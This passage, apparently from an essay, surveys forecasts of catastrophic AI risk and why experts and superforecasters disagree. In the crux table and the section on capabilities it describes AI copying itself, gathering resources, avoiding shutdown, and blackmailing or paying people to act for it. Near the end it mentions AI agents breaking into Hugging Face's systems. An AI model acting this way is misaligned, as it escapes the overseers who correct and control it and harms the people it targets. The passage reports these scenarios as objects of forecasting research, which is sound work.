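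If general forecasting skill led people to low estimates of extinction, the most accurate participants should have given lower estimates than the least accurate. They didn't, which weakens the argument for trusting superforecasters. The result doesn't support the most worried specialists either, since better forecasters didn't share their concern. But the argument for trusting AI specialists depends on their knowledge of AI, and a score that includes forecasts about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons is a poor test of that. The specialists' better forecasts of AI benchmarks are more relevant, although they show only that the specialists were better at predicting AI's capabilities.

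The study can rule out a strong link between forecasting accuracy and estimates of risk, but not a modest one. With 169 participants, a correlation of up to about 0.15 could easily go undetected. Luck also makes the measured correlation weaker than the real one. If forecasting skill had a correlation of 0.3 with low estimates of risk, but luck caused three-quarters of the variation in people's accuracy scores, the researchers would expect to see a correlation of only 0.15.

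Karger and colleagues found that people who strongly believed in AI risk gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when there is little risk of an embarrassing mistake. This is possible, but people who expect the danger to come from much more capable systems would also give a low probability for the next few years and a high one for 2100.

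More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The odds favouring the experts' forecast over the superforecasters' will rise ninefold if he has, but fall by a factor of only about 1.09 if he hasn't.

### Forecasts of AI progress since 2022

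Forecasters have since raised their expectations of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the report on LEAP's Wave 8, panelists again answered a question from the summer of 2025 about how much AI would affect society by 2040. They used a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

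Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between them halved in nine months, mostly because the superforecasters moved towards the experts. Most people changed their forecasts only a little, but 15% raised theirs by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

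Good forecasters also change their minds, but they shouldn't be able to predict in which direction. Someone who expects to raise their forecast next year already has a reason to raise it now. One upward revision could reflect surprising news, but a long series of them suggests that forecasters keep underestimating AI. AI researchers also brought their date for high-level machine intelligence forward from 2060 to 2047 in a single year.

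By spring 2026 the superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than the experts. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happened, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. The superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

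A month later, in Wave 9, the superforecasters' probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was still only about half the experts'. In 2022, some of the disagreement about risk seemed to come from different expectations about timing, but that can't explain this gap, because the two groups had nearly the same timelines. The remaining disagreement must be mostly about what advanced AI would do and how well people would respond.

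Even after these revisions, progress was faster than forecasters expected. On 20 April 2026, when the Wave 8 survey opened, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability took human experts about 1.5 hours. The surveyed experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

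Forecasters made a larger mistake about mathematics. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. There are seven of these famous problems, each with a $1 million prize. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI resolved one of them on 8 September with an unreleased model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude.

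Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, so a single miss proves little. But this one was in the same direction as the misses on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the olympiad. Experts and superforecasters had made similar forecasts in LEAP's Wave 2 in 2025, so the miss doesn't favour either group. The experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030.

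Many of the Wave 2 panelists who gave low probabilities reasoned from the base rate, since mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 25 years. Others cited the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and award, so their low answers may not have reflected doubts about AI's ability. Those who gave high probabilities paid more attention to AI's recent progress and to a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company was close to solving one of the problems. The base rate was misleading because most of those 25 years had passed before AI could do advanced mathematics.

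Precise wording can also keep a question open after most people would consider it settled. In June 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035. That question requires an AI system to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge guided Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis, so the resulting proof might not count even after publication.

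Someone who has underestimated AI's progress has a reason to raise their estimate of catastrophe, but perhaps not by much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Wave 9, the experts' median estimate of 5% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 implied a 37.5% chance of rapid progress, if progress could only be slow or rapid. Raising that chance to 70% would increase the estimate to 7.6%. Someone who thought even rapid progress was fairly safe would have less reason to change their estimate.

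### Scoring forecasters against one another

The organisers of the 2022 tournament also measured intersubjective accuracy, which is how well a person predicts other forecasters' answers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a version called reciprocal scoring:

1. Organisers choose people with excellent forecasting records and assign them at random to separate teams.
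2. Each team predicts the other team's median answer.
3. The organisers compare each prediction with that median, so forecasters learn their scores within days, even on questions about the distant future.

The idea goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who imagined a newspaper contest in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will find most attractive. They have no reason to choose the faces they like best themselves. Reciprocal scoring, in which each team tries to predict the other's answer, is meant to avoid this problem. If the other team is skilled and careful, and the teams can't coordinate, the best way to predict its answer should be to study the question and work out the most reasonable answer.

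Honest effort is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can improve their score by being the only one to change their answer. But if everyone expects everyone else to say 1%, saying 1% without thinking is also an equilibrium. The organisers therefore need rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical. Karger and colleagues recommend trusting the resulting scores only when they reduce noise or bias or help predict real outcomes.

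Reciprocal scoring can't detect a mistake that everyone makes. If the true risk is 3% but both teams overlook the same danger and say 0.4%, they will predict each other's answers perfectly. A forecaster who notices the danger and assumes the other team has too will score worse than one who missed it.

The tournament reduced this problem because participants also gave their own probabilities. A participant who believed 3% could say so and predict that others would say 0.4%, without losing anything. Paying for the predictions therefore didn't directly reward anyone for matching their own probability to other people's.

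The scores are a less reliable guide to whom to trust. People tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions, which psychologists call the false-consensus effect, so someone with a common opinion has an advantage in predicting other people's. About half the participants were superforecasters, most of whom gave low estimates of extinction risk, so people with low estimates had an advantage whether or not those estimates were right.

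*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the people who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. This looks like good evidence for the lower estimates, especially as Hadshar notes that people who predict others' views well also tend to be accurate on short-range questions. It is unclear whether the same is true of long-range questions.

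However, the later results from the 38 questions weaken this evidence. If the best predictors of others' views gave low estimates because they were good forecasters, the people with the best short-run records should have given low estimates too, but they didn't. The false-consensus effect would explain this, because it helps people predict their colleagues' views without helping them predict events. The 38 questions may also have been too few to identify the best forecasters.

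### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts too, and researchers can test their accuracy on the same short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that on 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, for the first time, and that other AIs came second and fifth.

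AI's forecasting ability also improved faster than some forecasters expected. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, report that Nate Silver predicted AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one or two years. Superforecasters still had a modest lead at that time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputes the July comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but some of its objections are reasonable. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the superforecasters worked mostly alone, although they usually do better in teams. On questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, AI systems also had access to the market price. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices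 it was given, so it may have mostly copied them.

In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, had clearly beaten the market price. Catastrophe questions have no similarly reliable price to copy, so a system that does well on ForecastBench by following the market may be much less skilled at forecasting catastrophes.

The Forecasting Research Institute takes the median of the four models' answers for the Automated AI Risk Outlook. The table compares the models' 10 September 2026 forecasts of an AI catastrophe with the human medians from LEAP's Wave 9.

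| Deadline | AI models | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 0.88% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 2.4% |

The models' risk estimates were higher than either human group's at every date. Their median for 2100 was about five times the superforecasters', even though AI systems and superforecasters have similar records on short-range questions. This is further evidence that forecasters can be equally accurate on ordinary questions and still disagree greatly about catastrophe.

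The four models' forecasts also differed. For 2050, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave the lowest probability, 1.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the highest, 7.5%. The median was 6%, so the other two must have been between 4.5% and 7.5%, fairly close to GPT-6 Astra's.

Their agreement adds less evidence than it seems to. All four models come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and were probably trained on much of the same text, including human experts' published estimates. By Goldman's test, a matching forecast from another model adds little evidence if that model would have produced it whether or not it was right. The combined forecast may also be unstable, since by October Harford reported it as less than 5% for 2050.

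The models also forecast the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 if AI progressed faster over the next six months than in each model's most likely scenario. Under that assumption, their combined forecast rose by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.67%. This result deserves extra caution because *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems tested by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

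### Weighting experts by test questions

Instead of giving every forecaster equal weight, an analyst can give more weight to those with better records. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, published the best-known method for doing this in 1991. Analysts have since used it to assess dangers such as volcanic eruptions, nuclear reactor accidents and melting ice sheets. It has five steps:

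1. The analyst writes test questions, usually ten or more, about quantities in the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them.
2. For each question, every expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. They should think the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the high one.
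3. The analyst gives each expert a calibration score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least as badly by chance.
4. The analyst also gives each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. This prevents people from doing well by giving ranges so wide that they are useless.
5. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' forecasts.

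The three values divide the possible answers into four ranges. For a perfectly calibrated expert, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall in these ranges over the long run. If *sᵢ* is the share that actually falls in each range, *pᵢ* is the share that should, and *N* is the number of questions, the analyst calculates:

2*N* × Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ* ÷ *pᵢ*)

This is zero for a perfect match and increases as the shares get further from the expected ones. A standard statistical distribution, the chi-squared with three degrees of freedom, converts it into the calibration score. Here are three invented experts who each answered 20 questions:

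| True answers in each range, from lowest to highest | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 |

The expert in the last row is badly overconfident, because half the true answers fell outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them. If the two had equal information scores, the expert in the middle row would get several thousand times as much weight as this one. A cutoff would normally exclude the overconfident expert, however famous they were.

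For extinction from AI, the weights would depend heavily on which test questions the analyst chose. If the analyst used all 38 questions from the tournament, experts and superforecasters would probably get similar weights, because their overall accuracy was similar. If the analyst used only the questions about AI progress, the AI experts would probably get more weight. An epidemiologist could reasonably ask for questions about how diseases spread. Cooke's method also tests people on ordinary quantities, such as prices and dates, which may not show whether they can tell a 0.4% risk from a 3% one.

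### Combining the two groups' estimates

If past accuracy doesn't identify a better group, a layperson can combine the groups' estimates instead. In 2022 the AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The simple average is:

(3% + 0.38%) ÷ 2 = 1.69%

The average is the right answer for someone who thinks that one of the groups is correct and that each is equally likely to be. The average depends mostly on the higher estimate. If the superforecasters had said 0.0038% instead of 0.38%, it would have fallen only to 1.5%.

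The other common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 3% is odds of 0.0309, and 0.38% is odds of 0.00381. The geometric mean is the square root of their product:

√(0.0309 × 0.00381) ≈ 0.0109

This corresponds to a probability of about 1.07%. The method suits someone who thinks both groups are imperfectly estimating the same risk, and that each is as likely to overestimate it by a given factor as to underestimate it by that factor. A very low estimate then has as much influence as a very high one. If the superforecasters had said 0.0038%, the result would have fallen tenfold, to about 0.11%.

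A layperson could also give the AI experts more weight because they were better at predicting AI progress. If the four results in the AI table count as a single piece of evidence that favours the experts by a factor of about 2.8, the weighted average of the two estimates is 2.3%. If they count as four independent pieces, it is almost 3%. Even the second, very generous reading of the experts' record gives less than twice the simple average.

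Both methods give an answer between the two estimates, which makes sense if the groups have mostly the same evidence. If their evidence were independent, the answer could be outside that range. Suppose both groups had started from a 10% chance of extinction and then found separate reasons to lower it to 3% and 0.38%. Someone who knew both sets of reasons should go lower than either group, to about 0.11%. If both had started from 0.1% and found separate reasons to raise it to the same two figures, the combined estimate should be about 10.5%. Neither calculation fits the tournament well, because the groups had spent months discussing the same arguments.

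## Whether shared arguments bring the groups together

Members of both groups in the 2022 tournament read each other's arguments, and most kept their original estimates. Philosophers have long debated whether people should keep their estimates after reading opposing arguments.

### What theory predicts

The philosopher David Christensen imagines two friends, equally good at mental arithmetic, who each calculate the per-person share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen argues that both should become much less confident, because neither has any reason, apart from the disputed sum itself, to think the other made the mistake. Adam Elga defends a similar position, the equal weight view. He suggests asking what chance you would have given yourself, before doing the sum, of being the one who was right if you and your friend disagreed. If your friend is equally good at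 arithmetic, the answer is 50%.

Thomas Kelly objects that this leaves out the evidence. If the bill comes to $43 each, the friend who said so added correctly and has better grounds for their answer than the other friend. Telling both to move halfway treats good and bad reasoning alike. Kelly later accepted that an equal's opinion is itself some evidence, so even the friend who was right may have to move a little toward the other's answer, but not necessarily halfway.

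The two views can lead to very different estimates of extinction risk. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% and an equally capable person puts it at 25%. Both should move to about 12.5% if they take the simple average, or to about 1.8% if they take the geometric mean of the odds. On Kelly's view, one of them might be right to stay close to their original figure, but an outsider who can't assess the evidence wouldn't know which one.

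Under Elga's view, people also have less reason to revise their opinions in complicated disputes than it may seem. People who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related moral and factual questions too. Each therefore thinks the other is wrong about those questions as well, and has no reason to regard them as an equal on abortion. Opinions about AI risk are also linked. In Field's survey, respondents who thought catastrophic risks were overstated also tended to think that future AI would be a tool without goals of its own and that people could always switch it off.

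In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two ideal reasoners can't disagree if they start from the same probabilities and their current probabilities are common knowledge between them. Each would treat the other's probability as a sign of evidence they lacked, and adjust their own. If a disagreement survives a long and open debate, the participants must have started from different probabilities or reasoned less than ideally.

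### Four months of paid persuasion

The tournament offered cash prizes for useful comments, but Karger and colleagues report that neither side materially changed the other's views. However, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction halved.

Karger and colleagues suspect that people were mostly looking for evidence that confirmed their opinions. But Aumann's theorem also allows for honest, careful people who started from very different probabilities to debate for four months and still disagree.

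There may also have been too little real debate. *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that many participants, perhaps including some of the AI experts, had seen little of the arguments about extinction before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them when they also had a dozen other questions to consider. One participant, Damien Laird, noticed that teams wrote fewer comments as the months went on. Peter McCluskey, the unusually worried superforecaster, had almost forgotten that intelligent people still thought recent advances in AI were mostly hype, and was unprepared to argue with them.

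### A second attempt with more time

The Forecasting Research Institute tested this objection in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics and 11 "concerned" participants spent eight weeks on this one subject. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their reasons well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them.

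The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history, and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarize the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

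Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Little of even that small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, shortly before the project began. Only one mentioned something that sounds like it came from the discussion, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, about as many lowered their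 estimates as raised them.

Both groups seem to have understood each other's arguments. At the end, participants listed the three best arguments for each position, and the two groups' lists largely matched. The sceptics knew that their opponents worried about the difficulty of alignment, the speed of progress and the pressure on companies to cut corners. The concerned participants knew that sceptics doubted long theoretical arguments and thought killing everyone would be very hard.

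However, a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project points out that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's list left out an important argument. This argument, which came first on the group's own list, was that humanity will survive only if many things go right. The sceptics' main argument was almost the reverse, that humanity will die out only if many things go wrong.

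The choice between these two starting points can matter more than any of the details. Suppose there are four challenges, each with an independent 30% chance of going badly. If extinction requires all four to go badly, its probability is:

0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8%

If survival requires all four to go well, the probability of extinction is:

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

The two calculations make the same assumptions about each challenge and differ only in whether one failure is enough. A sceptic could understand every separate argument about alignment or company incentives and still miss this difference. But one concerned participant described it clearly during the project, so at least some sceptics had the chance to consider it.

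### The search for a deciding question

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all about events before 2030. Participants spent ten minutes or less forecasting each of the 33 most promising, and about an hour on each of four. For every question, they estimated the chance of the event and the chance of an existential catastrophe if the event happened.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, sceptics | Chance, concerned | Catastrophe if it happens, sceptics | Catastrophe if it happens, concerned |
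|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| Two separate events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people | 0.25% | 5% | 1.3% | 17% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
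| At least two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% | 10% | 0.12% | 20% |

All the figures are medians. The question about evaluators was the best crux. Rosenberg and colleagues paired each sceptic with each concerned participant, and in 49 of the 121 pairs this question would reduce disagreement more than any other. They name METR, which tests AI systems, as an example of such an evaluator.

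They illustrate its effect with a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, gave a catastrophe a 0.2% chance and Yael gave it 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. The calculation has three steps:

1. If evaluators find the dangerous abilities, Yael goes up to 30.5% and Blake to 0.22%, so the gap widens to about 30.3 points.
2. If they don't, Yael drops to 19.4% and Blake to 0.196%, so the gap narrows to 19.2 points.
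3. Blake thinks the finding has a 15% chance and Yael thinks it has a 31.5% chance. Combining these gives 22%, so the average gap afterwards is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points.

Answering the best question available would therefore narrow a gap of more than 20 points by about one point. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and get a slightly larger reduction, of 5.35%, or 1.2 points. The narrowing would come mainly from the concerned group, which would be a little less worried if several years passed without the finding.

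Some of this disappointing result was unavoidable. A consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance therefore can't think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%. So the sceptics could not have expected any question to change their minds very much.

The same rule would have allowed the concerned participants to expect that they would probably become much less worried. Someone at 25% could consistently see a three-in-four chance of dropping to 1%, provided they would become almost certain of disaster in the remaining quarter of cases. The concerned participants didn't expect such a large drop by 2030, which is reasonable because 2030 is only a few years into a period that ends in 2100.

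Many events that feature in public arguments about AI would make little difference to either side's estimates. The median participant on each side would not change their estimate if the US economy grew by 4% a year, if AI became a partisan issue, or if the government required companies to test AI systems before releasing them. Both medians would also barely change if AI solved novel mathematical problems. AI's mathematical successes in 2026 surprised forecasters, but if these answers are a good guide, those successes have probably done little to bring the groups together.

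Participants cared more about whether people they already trusted would change their minds. The question about superforecasters was the most informative for the sceptics, and the question about alignment researchers was the most informative for the concerned group. If three of the five named researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change theirs. The answer to this question would probably leave the groups further apart. The sceptics' responses also support Elga's point, since the sceptics evidently didn't regard alignment researchers as equals whose change of mind would be informative.

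Forecasts like these change easily. After ten minutes of thinking about two deadly AI events, concerned participants gave a median estimate of 37% for the chance of a catastrophe if those events happened. The median was 17% when they had about an hour, below their starting figure, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Several participants also said that new government policies on AI would not change their estimates much, but their estimates did change during the project when governments began to take an interest.

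In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) also looked for better questions, by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters individually. They asked each person which events would change their estimate of extinction risk, and which later events would change it again, so each interview produced a branching set of possible futures. The researchers turned these into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters judged the questions that would be settled by 2030 to be about nine times as informative, on average, as popular AI questions on forecasting websites.

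The best of these questions was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and people would fail to respond effectively. Knowing the answer would give the superforecasters only about 6% of the information they would get from knowing whether extinction would happen. McCaslin and colleagues also found that superforecasters were less interested than experts in whether researchers had succeeded in aligning AI, and more interested in concrete harms. This matches the adversarial collaboration, but it is weak evidence because the samples were small. Also, all the experts were worried and all the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so the difference could come from either their training or their opinions.

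### More time and other kinds of harm

The groups agreed much more when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider range of harms over the next thousand years. The question covered six severe harms: extinction caused by human misuse of AI, by an AI deliberately, or by an AI accidentally; a fall of more than half in the world's population; and very low human well-being caused by misuse or by the AI itself.

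| Outcome | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 | 20 |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 | 31 |
| Any of the six severe harms by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 | 27 |
| Any of the six severe harms within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 |

The definition and the timescale affect the gap in different ways. Counting more kinds of harm by 2100 cuts the ratio between the groups from 167 to less than five, but the difference in percentage points actually grows. Extending the period to a thousand years reduces both. The concerned group expected nearly all the danger before 2100, and gave only 3% to the following century and 1% to the eight centuries after that. The sceptics gave those two periods 12% and 20%. (Their medians for the three periods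 add up to about 40% rather than 30%, because medians of separate questions don't have to add up.)

The 30% and 40% make the two groups look closer than they are. The sceptics gave a large fall in well-being through human misuse of AI a 4% chance by 2100, twice the concerned group's figure. They gave an AI that deliberately causes extinction a 0.02% chance, compared with the concerned group's 12%. Two people can therefore give similar totals for "severe harm" when one thinks a fall in well-being through misuse is the likelier harm and the other thinks extinction is. Nobody has shown any skill at forecasting a thousand years ahead, which is another reason to give the agreement less weight.

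The sceptics were still concerned about AI. Several called their own estimates worryingly high, and one thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance. The groups disagree less about whether AI is dangerous than their answers about extinction risk this century suggest.

### Capabilities and consequences

Disagreement about what AI will be able to do explains only part of the gap. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The median answer was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics, and three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen.

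The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. The last few per cent of tasks might be hard to automate, as they have been for self-driving cars. Robots might lag behind software, leaving even a highly intelligent AI with little control over physical resources. People might also decide not to use the technology widely. The sceptics gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without wide deployment, compared with the concerned group's 4%. The concerned group replied that an AI could act through people it paid or blackmailed, and that human-level AI would quickly speed up its own improvement.

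The groups also disagreed about the economy. The concerned group's median chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070 was 43%, and the sceptics' was 2%. Every sceptic gave a lower chance than every concerned participant. This difference may not explain their other disagreements, because participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Some argued that such fast growth would mean AI was under control, and others that AI useful enough to produce it would also be powerful enough to be dangerous. Learning whether such growth will happen would probably leave the two groups further apart.

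The largest disagreement was about what goals very capable AI would have and whether people could restrain it. The concerned group's estimate was 600 times the sceptics' for extinction that an AI causes intentionally, but only about 17 times for extinction through human misuse, which doesn't require the AI to have dangerous goals. Concerned participants thought that almost any ambitious goal would lead an AI to seek resources and remove threats, including people. Sceptics replied that most possible goals don't involve killing anyone, that violence and deception have drawbacks, and that an AI trained on human writing would probably absorb some human values.

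### People who have not heard the arguments

The people in these projects knew much more about the case for catastrophe than most AI researchers do, so their failure to agree doesn't show that arguments never matter.

In Field's survey, the experts who knew the vocabulary of AI safety were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some of the scepticism may arise because experts don't know the research, rather than because they disagree with it.

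The evidence that shared arguments bring the groups together is fairly weak. People who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The causation could also run the other way, because worried people have more reason to read about AI safety.

Field tested the effect of arguments more directly by giving each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings raised it no more than the news article did. The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect,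 because only 87 people were split across the four texts and each read for less than five minutes.

A longer presentation changed some minds at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, for 35 minutes and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares 89 people's answers from before and after the event. Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

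| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The less people had heard before the event, the more it changed their estimates. Of the ten self-described experts, two became less worried and none became more worried, though two people are too few to show a trend. In the adversarial collaboration, too, people who already knew the arguments hardly changed their minds when they heard them again.

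The study doesn't show that ignorance keeps most people calm. The audience was self-selected, and Soares and Kestin both ran the event and wrote the study. Some people may have raised their estimates because they felt they were expected to. A persuasive sceptic might have lowered the same newcomers' estimates. Unlike in Field's sample, people's estimates before the talk were unrelated to how much they knew about the subject.

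### Ignorance, starting points and standards of proof

Ignorance of the arguments is a poor explanation for the gap between the most engaged sceptics and the most worried experts. The sceptics in the collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could explain their opponents' case, and at the end they put the risk at 0.12%. Ignorance may, though, explain part of the difference between AI safety researchers and the many AI researchers who have never studied the subject.

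Different starting points explain much more of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned participants started from the many large mammals that died out when humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim.

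If people disagreed only about the starting probability, though, they would agree about what new evidence shows, and by Bayes' rule any event would multiply both sides' odds by the same factor. The forecasts in the collaboration don't fit this. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, the sceptics' median odds of a catastrophe would be about ten times what they would be otherwise, and the concerned group's only 1.1 times. If the alignment researchers became less worried, the concerned group's odds would be less than a seventh of what they would be otherwise, while the sceptics' would stay the same. These medians may come from different people, and someone who already expects dangerous abilities learns less from seeing them. But the contrast is large, and it matches what the participants said.

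The two groups said they had different standards of proof. The sceptics wanted to see AI systems doing dangerous things, and gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, because such arguments about the future have often been wrong. The concerned participants thought that theory is the best guide available when something has no precedent, and that waiting for a demonstration could mean waiting too long.

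One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asks whether the concerned group trusts long arguments in general or only this one, which would look like special pleading. Another thinks the difference may come from the positions themselves rather than from temperament, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while their opponents can point to the record. A third replies that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever has to rely on them, and that failing to persuade clever people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that this one isn't good enough. The second point would be more convincing if those records covered events of this kind.

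Different standards of proof therefore best explain why debate achieved so little, and different starting points probably explain much of the gap that existed beforehand. The two are hard to separate completely, because how much a person trusts theoretical arguments is itself part of their starting point. This conclusion rests mainly on a debate in spring 2023 among 22 people whom the organisers chose because they disagreed. It would be stronger if the sceptics responded to demonstrations of danger from AI as they said they would. In June 2026, the superforecasters on the LEAP panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.4%. AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems the next month, so the superforecasters' next answers to that question will be a partial test.

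## How training, selection and interests shape expert risk judgements

People who disagree about AI also disagree about what would count as proof of danger, and their standards may come partly from their training and their jobs. Social scientists have asked scientists about the risks in earlier disputes over nuclear waste, chemicals, genetically modified crops and nanotechnology. Each time, the scientists' opinions of the risk varied with their field, their employer, or both.

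### Nuclear waste and toxic chemicals

*Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) compared the opinions of 1,011 scientists and engineers. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. The life scientists also objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who hadn't agreed to them. This objection is moral, so some of the disagreement about nuclear waste probably had little to do with physics or biology.

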